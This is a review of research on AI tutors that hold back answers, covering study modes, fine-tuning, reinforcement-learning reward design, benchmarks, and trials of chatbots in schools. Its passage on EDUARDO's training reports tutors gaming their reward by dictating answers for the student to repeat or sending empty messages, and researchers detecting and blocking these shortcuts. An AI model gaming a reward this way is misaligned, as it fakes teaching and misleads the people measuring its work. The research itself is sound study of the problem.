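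Some newer models give away the solution far less often. When Macina and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5% of conversations and Qwen3.8-27B in 9%, without special training as tutors. The older Qwen3-14B did so in 98%. The researchers also used TutorMoments, a benchmark that recreates moments from real tutoring sessions with a simulated student. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for avoiding too much help and 0.48 for making the student justify her reasoning. When the prompt included the benchmark's criteria, those scores rose to 0.97 and 0.92.

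A model that has the criteria can tailor its responses to them, so those gains may not mean better teaching. But prompting can now make the strongest models hold back, contrary to the 2025 view. Getting a model to hold back the right things is still difficult. In the chemistry study, a single instruction not to give the answer also stopped the hints.

### Study modes, and who can switch them off

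OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer a mode that turns their general chatbot into a guided tutor. A student normally has to choose it.

OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. It ran on custom instructions, which the company could revise quickly as students used them (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistency, and planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

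Study mode now works with every ChatGPT model and plan. A student can leave it by deleting the word "Study" from the message box, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can set "Study hours", when new chats start in study mode but existing chats are unaffected. Administrators of some university accounts can require study mode. Neither setting covers Projects or the custom chatbots that OpenAI calls GPTs. OpenAI warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

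Google's version is Guided Learning. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, introduced it with a physics problem that the ordinary chatbot answered at once and the new mode began to break into steps. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes it as a toggle in the prompt box, and Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* still has students select it. Younger children may soon be choosing whether to turn it on, because in August 2026 Google (2026) began opening Gemini in its Classroom software to students of all ages, if their school's administrator allows it.

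Anthropic first offered a learning mode to universities in April 2025. It opened the mode to everyone that August as a writing style called "Learning", which users could turn off at any time, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported. The mode is now harder to find. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that students have to install Learning from a directory of add-ons and then activate it in a conversation. Students who used the study projects could also edit the tutor's ready-made instructions, as Salman notes in *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, so a student could have deleted the line about homework.

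A student who turns on one of these modes has already decided to do some of the work, while one who only wants to finish her homework can stay in the ordinary chat, where the instructions don't apply. The modes were also inconsistent when they were new. Perczel and colleagues held dozens of informal test conversations with all three in 2025 and found that they gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and often rephrased a problem instead of finding out why the student was confused. All three companies have released newer models since.

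### Fine-tuning on examples of teaching

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples so that it learns to imitate them. The best-known attempt to use it in education is Google's LearnLM. According to Perczel and colleagues, Google's team first paid people to act out tutoring sessions, but those pretending to be students produced data too noisy to train on. The team then generated artificial conversations with guidance from education experts. A model trained on these did better on benchmarks of skills such as guiding students to answers and identifying misconceptions.

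Google later switched to training the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer wrote, using fine-tuning to make prompts more effective. The LearnLM team had found it "prohibitively difficult" to define ideal tutoring, and a separate fine-tuned model was costly to maintain while the general models kept improving. Google has since brought LearnLM into its main products. In a guide for universities, Google (2026) describes Gemini for Education as built on Gemini 3 Pro and "powered by LearnLM".

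Perczel and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on records from 100,000 hours of real tutoring. A simulated student, trained on data from the same tutoring company, talked twice as much with their model, and the conversations had 50% more turns. Whether more talk led to more learning is unknown. The records also come from projects that lasted months, such as writing a research paper, so they may be poor training data for helping someone with one equation.

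Training a model to imitate good tutoring can also make it worse at mathematics. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on conversations that AI judges had approved as good tutoring. The model still gave away the solution in 36% of conversations, slightly more often than before the training, and its score on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 75% to 66%. A tutor that makes more mistakes is also more likely to approve a student's mistakes.

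### Rewarding later success

In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries something, receives a score, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This takes far more conversations than researchers could hold with real students (about 25,600 in a typical training run by Macina and colleagues), so a second language model plays the student.

In the method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which later work calls TutorRL, the tutor was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They worked on problems that the student solved alone no more than 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in view, and the tutor received this reward:

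reward = solve rate + λ × (teaching score − 1)

The solve rate is the share of those attempts that were correct. The teaching score is 1 if AI judges accept the conversation as helpful and free of given-away answers, and 0 if any of them rejects it. A rejected conversation therefore loses λ, a number that the designers choose in advance. Made-up solve rates show what it does:

| What the tutor does | Solve rate | Teaching score | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.5 |
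|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Guides the student | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With no penalty, stating the answer pays best, because the student can read it in the conversation and copy it. In this example, guiding pays better once λ is above 0.35. The real results on 500 new problems followed the same pattern, though not smoothly:

| λ | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
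|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Models trained with a low penalty sometimes gave away fragments of the solution instead, with questions such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. Google's LearnLM 2.0 gave away the solution in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM holds back too much when a student needs direct help.

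They describe the results as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But the solve rate measures performance, since the student can see the tutor's words. Some of the fall from 36 points to 21 may only reflect less copying, and the table doesn't show how much.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on TutorRL, changed the test in a method they named EDUARDO. It has three conditions:

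- The student takes the test on a new variant of the problem. If the tutored problem asked for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the test might ask for those of 34,034, which is 50.
- During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. The student sees only its own messages.
- The tutor gets a fixed penalty if an AI judge finds that it made a factual error or handed over the solution, however well the student did.

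Suppose a tutor tells the algebra student that 3(x − 4) is 3x − 12 and x is 17, and she replies "OK, thanks." Once the tutor's words are hidden, she can see only that reply, which won't help her solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8. If she had written "the 3 multiplies the 4 too, so it's 3x − 12", she could use that explanation to solve the new equation.

The judge fails a conversation for handover if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves the student only the arithmetic. This applies even if the tutor phrases the step as a question, so "what is 3 times 4?" could fail too.

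The reward depends on how much more often the student solves the new variant after the conversation than before it:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If a student solves a problem in 25% of attempts before tutoring and 55% after, the gain is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40% of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 80% to 88% also gives 0.40, so a tutor can get the same reward on an easy problem as on a hard one. If the student gets worse, the reward is the second rate minus the first, which is negative. Long messages and long hidden reasoning reduce a positive reward.

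During development, the tutors learned shortcuts. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it remained in the student's own messages. Others sent empty remarks and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone. The researchers checked for such shortcuts by reading conversations and by using another AI judge to estimate how much of the work the student did alone. Under one of the fixed rules, any tutor that dictates what the student should write now fails.

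### Why the tutor still told the answer

One might expect the first two conditions to be enough, since a student can't copy the answer to a problem the tutor never discussed. To find out, Macina and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, again with one condition missing each time. The last column shows how often a scoring model from the benchmark MathTutorBench preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's:

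| Training | Solution handed over | Simulated gain | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 31% | 0.25 | 78% |
| No penalty for errors or handover | 61% | 0.23 | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 47% | 0.23 | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 13% | 0.24 | 65% |

The 13% is unreliable, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give anything away.

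Without the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often, but the simulated student's gain hardly changed. It was about 0.24 whether the student worked out the answer or copied it. Even models that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, so much of the gain must come from the student's own attempts. The new test stopped rewarding the tutor for giving away the solution but didn't penalise it for doing so, and reinforcement learning doesn't remove behaviour that doesn't lower the reward.

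The simulation therefore gives no evidence that handover hurts learning. The designers assumed that it does and built the assumption into the penalty. Much research supports this assumption, but it isn't always right. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, students who got the answer and an explanation after one attempt scored higher than students who got hints first. A tutor that gave the answer after one attempt would fail EDUARDO's test for handover.

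Measured handover rates also depend on the test. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave away the solution in 29% of conversations in the TutorRL experiments and 93% in the later test. A trained TutorRL model gave it away in 83% of conversations in the later test, though every version with a penalty had stayed at or below about 25% in the TutorRL experiments. The later test's stricter definition probably explains part of the difference, along with changes in the prompt and the judge.

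### What the trained tutor stopped doing

The largest EDUARDO model, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the solution in about 9% of conversations, roughly as often as before its training, but the training changed how it taught. On TutorMoments, explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, while requests for a justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. In one conversation, a student had to decide whether Katie's sequence, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles, was arithmetic. The untrained model explained the difference between them, while the trained one asked the student what the difference was.

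Training also eliminated the model's prompts for students to work independently. Human tutors use such prompts to reduce their support as a student improves, which helps the student on later problems. But each training conversation covered a single problem and ended with the test, so reducing help brought the tutor no benefit. QUADRATIC, the algebra program from the 1990s, reduced its help after every success because its designers had programmed it to. To reduce help in a system built on a model like EDUARDO, designers would have to train the model on several problems in a row, or have the exercise page set the next equation with the tutor unavailable.

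### Students and judges made of software

The simulated student is a weak stand-in for a real one. Macina and colleagues keep its weights fixed during training, so it can "learn" only what is in its own messages, and it takes the test immediately with those messages in view. It can't forget over a week, so this training can't reveal whether a difficulty is desirable. Its instructions also tell it to cooperate because there will be a test, so the tutor gets little practice with a student who demands the answer and threatens to leave.

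In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more varied simulated student. Their program lists the skills a problem requires and how well the student has mastered each, and updates the list during the conversation. It also sets traits such as attention and perseverance, so the student may ask for help or wander off the subject. Experts asked to distinguish the program's replies from a real student's were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

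PEARL's reward, however, does not include a test of the student. An AI judge scores the conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, control of answer leaks, guidance and emotional support. Training raised the leak-control score from 41 to 77 out of 100, according to a separate AI judge. It also lengthened conversations from about 7 rounds to 17, and a real student might have given up well before the end. Chang and colleagues curbed this by adding a penalty for length.

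Chang's team also asked experienced teachers to compare conversations without knowing which model had produced them. The teachers preferred PEARL to the model it was trained from in 64% of comparisons and preferred the original model in 31%. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL by 56% to 38%, although both were general models that had only been prompted to teach by questioning. Designers who can use the strongest models may get better results from a good prompt than from specially training a smaller model.

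### What the benchmarks score

Most claims about these tutors are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. MathTutorBench has nine tasks, including solving problems, locating a student's mistake and writing the next reply in a tutoring conversation. A scoring model compares that reply with a human teacher's, and the largest EDUARDO model's reply scored higher in 89% of 500 conversations. Macina led both the team that created the benchmark and the team that built the tutor, so the result is less independent than an outsider's test would be.

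MathTutorBench's scoring model may also be unreliable for scoring whole conversations. Chang and colleagues had teachers choose the better conversation in each of 300 pairs. The model's choice matched the teachers' in 50.7% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, while Chang and colleagues' own scoring model matched in 82%. The comparison was not quite fair, because MathTutorBench's model was built mainly to compare single replies, but researchers have used it to score whole conversations too.

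Even a scoring model that always agreed with teachers would measure only opinions about teaching. TutorBench, another benchmark, has the same limitation because it grades replies against lists of criteria. Neither method tests students afterward. In the TutorMoments transcripts, about 29% of the human tutors' moves were telling answers or solving problems together with the student. Models that teach this way get low marks, but the marks don't show whether those tutors' students learned any less.

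## How the choice of test and comparison shapes a trial's result

Researchers need a trial with real students to find out whether a tutor that holds back answers teaches more than one that gives them. Even then, the same lesson can look like a success or a failure, depending on when students take the test, what it covers and who is in the comparison group.

### One lesson, four tests

Suppose a school randomly divides its eighth-graders into three groups for an hour of practice on equations such as 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. One group has a paper worksheet with the answers at the back. The second has the same problems and an answering chatbot, and the third has the same problems and a guided tutor. These invented figures are the average percentages of correct answers:

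| Test | No AI | Answering chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tool | 55 | 95 | 75 |
| Unaided test the same day | 60 | 64 | 70 |
| Unaided test a week later | 54 | 48 | 58 |
| Unaided test on a new kind of equation | 40 | 32 | 38 |

The chatbot group leads during practice because the chatbot does most of the solving. On a test the same day, its students can still imitate the solutions they have just read, so they stay ahead of the worksheet group, which spent part of the hour stuck. A week later, the chatbot group has forgotten more because its students seldom had to recall the steps themselves. The worksheet group does best on the new equations, such as 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4, which have a minus sign before the bracket, a form nobody practised. Its students had only the final answers to go by, so they got used to finding their own mistakes, while the guided tutor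 showed its students where to look.

If the SD is 20 points on every test, the chatbot's effect compared with no AI is 2.0 SD during practice, 0.2 on the same day, −0.3 a week later and −0.4 on the new equations. A researcher who gave only one of these tests could honestly report any of these effects, depending on which test they chose. Real tools may produce other patterns, and students who study a chatbot's explanations carefully could score higher than students without AI on every test.

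Research on programming shows that results depend heavily on whether students have AI during the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of exam results. The AI group scored 0.76 SD higher than the comparison group when it could also use AI in the exam, and 0.06 SD lower when it couldn't, though chance could easily explain that second difference. The overall average of 0.14 SD is therefore a poor estimate for either kind of exam. Only three of the studies allowed AI in the exam, so the size of the gap between the two results is uncertain.

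Delayed tests are rare. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics updated every two months, included 74 results by November 2026. All but three came from tests given right after the lessons.

### Compared with what?

The guided tutor's group averaged 58% after a week. Whether that is impressive depends on the other group, as four more invented results show:

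| Comparison group | Its average | Tutor's effect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 38 | 1.0 SD | Is practising with the tutor better than not practising? |
| Ordinary class practice | 54 | 0.2 SD | Does the tutor improve on what the school does now? |
| Same software without AI | 56 | 0.1 SD | What does the AI add to the exercises and marking? |
| Human tutor | 62 | −0.2 SD | Could the AI replace a person? |

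Comparing an AI tutor with no practice makes the tutor look better than it is and provides the least information about it. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI. Unsurprisingly, they did better than students who had no study sessions. Ordinary teaching is a more useful comparison for a school, but a new tool often comes with extra time or new materials, which may cause some of the gain. In a trial lasting months, students in the "no AI" group may also use a chatbot at home.

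The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo compared the same software with and without AI, which removes most of these problems. When an AI tutor is compared with a human one, even a small negative effect might be acceptable if the AI costs far less. The best way to test how much a tutor should withhold is to compare two AI tools that differ only in how they respond.

In 1983 the education researcher Richard Clark argued that a medium such as television or a computer doesn't cause learning, and that the teaching method used with it is often responsible. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, applied this argument to the studies behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT. They checked whether the two groups in each study had similar teaching methods, equal practice with the kind of task on the test, and equal time. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other has no help,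 for instance, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or simply having help made the difference. Their rule for teaching methods was lenient, since it counted any two kinds of feedback as a match, but many studies still failed the checks, and others described their lessons too vaguely to judge.

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, had already audited some of the same studies. Only a small minority used a valid measure of learning and clearly described what both the ChatGPT group and the comparison group did.

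The teacher's role may also matter. Strohmaier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Offering a tutor and using it

Researchers can randomly choose which students are offered a tutor, but the students decide whether to use it. Suppose using the tutor raises scores by 0.25 SD, and 40% of the students offered it use it. The average score of everyone offered it then rises by only 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 SD. This 0.10 SD is the *effect of the offer*, the figure a school needs before buying the tutor.

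A designer may care more about the *effect of use*. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of students who used the tutor, which here gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 SD. The estimate holds only if the offer does not affect students who ignore it and if nobody in the comparison group gets the tutor.

Comparing students who used a tutor with those who didn't can make a useless tutor look effective, because the students who choose to use it may be the ones who would score higher anyway. Suppose a school offers 200 students a tutor that teaches nothing. Half are keen and would score 70 on the test with or without it, and 80 of them use the tutor. The other half would score 50, and 20 of them use it. The users then average 66 and the non-users 54, a difference of 12 points.

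*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a recent study of Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to it. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardized test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The frequent users may have been more motivated, in which case the comparison could overstate the tutor's benefit. It could also understate the benefit, because teachers were encouraged to use Goblins with struggling students.

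Companies sometimes report results only for students who used a product as recommended. Barshay cites a rule of thumb that about 5% of students do so. In the Arizona study, only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a common recommendation for educational software.

### Researchers' tests, standardized tests and grades

Tests that researchers write themselves tend to show larger effects than standardized tests, mainly because they cover less material. Suppose a tutor raises the share of bracket equations that students can solve from 50% to 70%. On a researcher's test of ten such equations, the average score rises by two questions, which is an effect of 0.8 SD if the SD is 2.5 questions. On a standardized test with 40 questions, four of them on brackets, the same learning raises the average score by 0.8 of a question, which is an effect of 0.1 SD if the SD is 8 questions.

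A researcher's test may also resemble the practice problems so closely that one group has, in effect, rehearsed it. A standardized test avoids this but can miss real learning on a small topic. Different standardized tests can also give different results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who review this research at Stanford University, describe a study of Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing. Sixth-graders who used it scored higher than others on a state test but not significantly higher on MAP, another widely used test.

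Course grades are harder to interpret because they usually include homework and participation. Suppose homework counts for 40% of a grade and an unaided exam for 60%, and a student scores 70 on both. With a chatbot, her homework score rises to 95 while her exam score falls to 62. Her grade rises from 70 to 75, although she has learned less. A grade can also fall when a tool reduces participation but not learning. When grades and engagement both fell in a trial at the University of Maryland, it was impossible to tell from the grades alone whether students had learned less or only participated less.

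Exam averages can also mislead if a tool changes who takes the exam. In an online economics course in Türkiye, AI-written messages led more students to take the final but did not significantly change scores. If the extra students were weaker than the rest, they would have lowered the average, which could have hidden some learning gains.

### Small trials and missing results

Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.1 SD, and 100 research teams each test it on 50 students, half of them with the tutor. With so few students, results vary widely by chance, and a measured effect has to reach nearly 0.6 SD to be statistically significant. About five teams would get a significant positive result. If only those five published, the average published effect would be about 0.7 SD, seven times the true one. A meta-analysis of the five trials would make this inflated estimate look more certain.

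Researchers on AI in education have reason to suspect publication bias. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, found that two-thirds of journal calls for papers on the subject specifically invited research on benefits, according to Barshay.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and tried to correct for publication bias. The correction cut the average effect to about a third of its original size, or 0.20 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. Such corrections rely on assumptions about which results are missing, so 0.20 SD is a rough estimate. The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −1.5 and 1.9 SD.

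### How many studies can show cause and effect

In November 2026, Walker and colleagues published an updated review, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They judged that 52 of the studies they had reviewed gave strong evidence of cause and effect. That is about 3% of the 1,686 papers in their repository at the end of June, but many of the others were never meant to test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest batch, 32 met this standard and 201 were randomized trials or *quasi-experiments*, which compare groups without assigning them at random.

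A language model did part of the screening, so it may have discarded some good studies before a person saw them. Other counts are higher because their criteria are looser. The economist David Deming read more than 75 studies, most of them randomized, for *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) and found in them "some cause for optimism."

Of the 52 studies, 42 examined tools for students. Most of the new ones were in colleges and universities, and only five of those on student tools were in American schools. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Part of the evidence for this compares students who chose to use AI in different ways, which has the same problem as comparing heavy and light users. In some studies, gains lasted three days to a week,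 but the review found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

### Meta-analyses and their critics

The best-known meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning, published by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan in May 2025, reported an average effect of 0.87 SD on learning performance, which is larger than VanLehn's estimate for human tutors. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis. Lawson and colleagues examined the 20 included articles they had not already checked and found one duplicate, one retracted article, one article with no comparison between groups and one that was itself a meta-analysis.

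O'Neill then audited 14 from a set of 39 meta-analyses that had all reported benefits from AI in education, and found serious flaws in all 14. One of his objections was that "AI" is not a single way of teaching, which would be a problem even if the statistics were perfect. Elizabeth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared such a broad study to asking whether mathematics education works, which depends on how someone teaches it.

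Strohmaier and colleagues respond to some of this criticism by covering only mathematics, questioning authors about suspicious data and publishing their corrections. Their latest version removed one study because it had used another team's data without saying so. Across the remaining 37 studies, with 6,061 participants, the average effect was 0.52 SD (interval 0.32 to 0.72). They found weak evidence against publication bias. Adjusting for it lowered the estimate slightly, to 0.50, but widened the interval to 0.00 to 0.72.

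Even this average is hard to apply to an AI tutor. Seventeen of the studies were not randomized, and the 12 that randomly assigned individual students had a lower average of 0.35 SD. Some of the 37 used AI to help teachers prepare lessons, so the average doesn't only reflect students talking to a chatbot. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore focus more on how the studies with larger effects differ from the rest, though they note that these patterns don't establish causes.

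The critics have not shown that AI fails to help. Bartoš and colleagues, quoted in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, consider a benefit plausible but think the evidence is too weak to support recommendations to schools. For a designer deciding whether to give the algebra student a hint or the full solution, one careful trial that compares the two on a later unaided test is more useful than an average over dozens of different uses of AI.

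## Trials of chatbots that answer on request

The best-known trial of an answering chatbot took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). The researchers gave some students a chatbot that answered on request, others a guided tutor, and the rest no AI. Students with the answering chatbot did better during practice than those without AI, but worse on the exam that followed. Later studies of other tasks and students have found losses, gains and no effect.

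### A high school in Turkey

Nearly 1,000 ninth to eleventh grade students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. The students then practised on their own and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

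The three groups differed only during practice, when classes without AI used their textbooks and notes, and the others got laptops with one of two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers assigned whole classes to a group, but the school had already placed students in those classes at random, so the groups should have been alike. The main analysis left out honours classes, which the school filled differently.

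*GPT Base* worked much like ChatGPT. Its instructions told it to tutor the student through the problem, but also to follow her instructions carefully, so it usually gave the solution if she asked for it. *GPT Tutor* had much longer instructions, which the 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces for one problem. The student had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The school's teachers had written three kinds of material for the tutor:

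- The correct solution in steps: find the slope of the first line, which is 2/3, give the new line the same slope, write its equation and simplify it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.
- Likely mistakes and responses to them. If a student took the slope to be 2, for example, the tutor should warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.
- An opening question for a student who had made no progress, about what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

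GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's work before helping. It had to reveal as little as possible at first, then more if the student still struggled. It could go as far as the next step but could never give the full solution. It could also tell the student whether their own answer was right.

The table shows the average score without AI, and the scores that the estimated effects imply for the other two groups:

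| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tool | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without it | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, GPT Base lowered scores by 17%, which is 5.4 points or about 0.2 SD. These estimates adjust for students' earlier grades, their teachers and other factors. In a simpler comparison planned in advance, the loss was 3.5 points and still statistically significant.

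The GPT Tutor group scored about the same on the exam as the group without AI. The margin of error allows for a true effect of roughly 0.1 SD in either direction, so the guided tutor probably did little harm, but there is no sign that students learned more from it than from a textbook. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The exam came straight after practice and used the same kinds of problems, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered later or whether they could solve new kinds of problems.

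### Copied answers and wrong answers

In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at mathematics than current models. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, only 51% of its answers were correct. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. GPT Tutor had the correct solution in its instructions, so it rarely made mistakes.

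Bastani and colleagues think students who used GPT Base did badly on the exam mainly because they had copied answers without thinking, rather than because it had taught them wrong methods. Most of these students began by asking for the answer or pasting in the question. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered their practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students who were following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic mistakes. When GPT Base had used a wrong method on a practice problem, students did not do significantly worse on the matching exam question.

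The same analysis is consistent with wrong answers having played some part. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it implies a gain in practice about as large as GPT Tutor's, so the gap between the two tools in practice came mostly from GPT Base's mistakes. The estimated exam loss for those problems was 3.5 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding solutions and in being more accurate, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences.

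Students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam than students without AI, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they had not.

### After the AI disappears

A more accurate model does not necessarily prevent the loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which some participants had GPT-5 available while they answered a series of questions. The model's instructions contained the solutions, so these participants could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. After 5 to 12 questions, the AI disappeared without warning and they had to answer three more without it. A comparison group answered all the questions without AI.

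The participants were people in the United States recruited online. They could skip any question, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. These are the results for the last three questions:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
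| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying. It excluded only 6 of 191 people in the AI group, compared with 43 of 163 in the comparison group. The second experiment instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. All three experiments support the claim that people solved fewer problems after using AI, but the evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker.

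In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%. This fits the idea that copying answers lowers later performance, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access but said they did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Both groups had practised without AI, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

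The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody was tested later. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to learn fractions or to keep trying once the help ended. A student with an exam the following week might have used the AI differently.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to an ordinary chatbot helped. In spring 2025, they gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. Half of the groups could also use AI, and had ChatGPT open on their computers with GPT-4o. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

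All the students then took a five-question test without AI. Access to AI raised the average score from 56.3% to 63.5%, or by 0.28 SD. About a week later, they took a second, unannounced test. Students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The difference of 0.21 SD was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Graders also rated their new essays, written without AI, 0.24 SD higher in overall quality.

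Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, according to both their own reports and the supervisors'. Excluding students who broke the rules lowers the gain from 0.28 SD to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on which reports the researchers use to identify them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating there can't explain the later gain.

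Both groups spent the same total time on the task, but students with AI spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching. According to the chat logs, 61% of those who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who used it for explanations, including those who also had it draft text, did better than the comparison group on both tests. Those who only had it do the work handed in better essays in the first session but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later.

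These comparisons between users are weak evidence, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only about half a dozen were in the group that let it do the work. The comparison between students with and without access to AI is stronger, because the researchers assigned access at random. It shows that unrestricted access can help when most students use it to understand the material.

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect in a larger experiment on a similar task. The 572 participants studied a new topic with web browsing only, with AI assistance or with a guided form of AI access, and then took an exam without AI. Those with AI attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well on the exam as the others. The AI must have made up for the missing practice, or the practice must have added little.

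Guided access appeared to benefit women with high grades most, while its effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. In an exploratory analysis, students who pasted more of the practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions but did worse on the exam. High-achieving women pasted the least. Here too, students chose how to use the AI, so pasting may not have caused the lower scores.

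### Homework in a Chinese county

Unlike these experiments, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed students who used AI for months on their own homework, without assigning anyone to use it. It combined 30 months of school records with a June 2025 survey of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. About 80% of the students said they had already started using generative AI.

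For each student, the researchers compared scores before and after the month in which the student started using AI. They subtracted the change among students who never used AI over the same period. Suppose users fall from 100 to 82 while non-users fall from 100 to 98. The estimated effect is then

(82 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −16.

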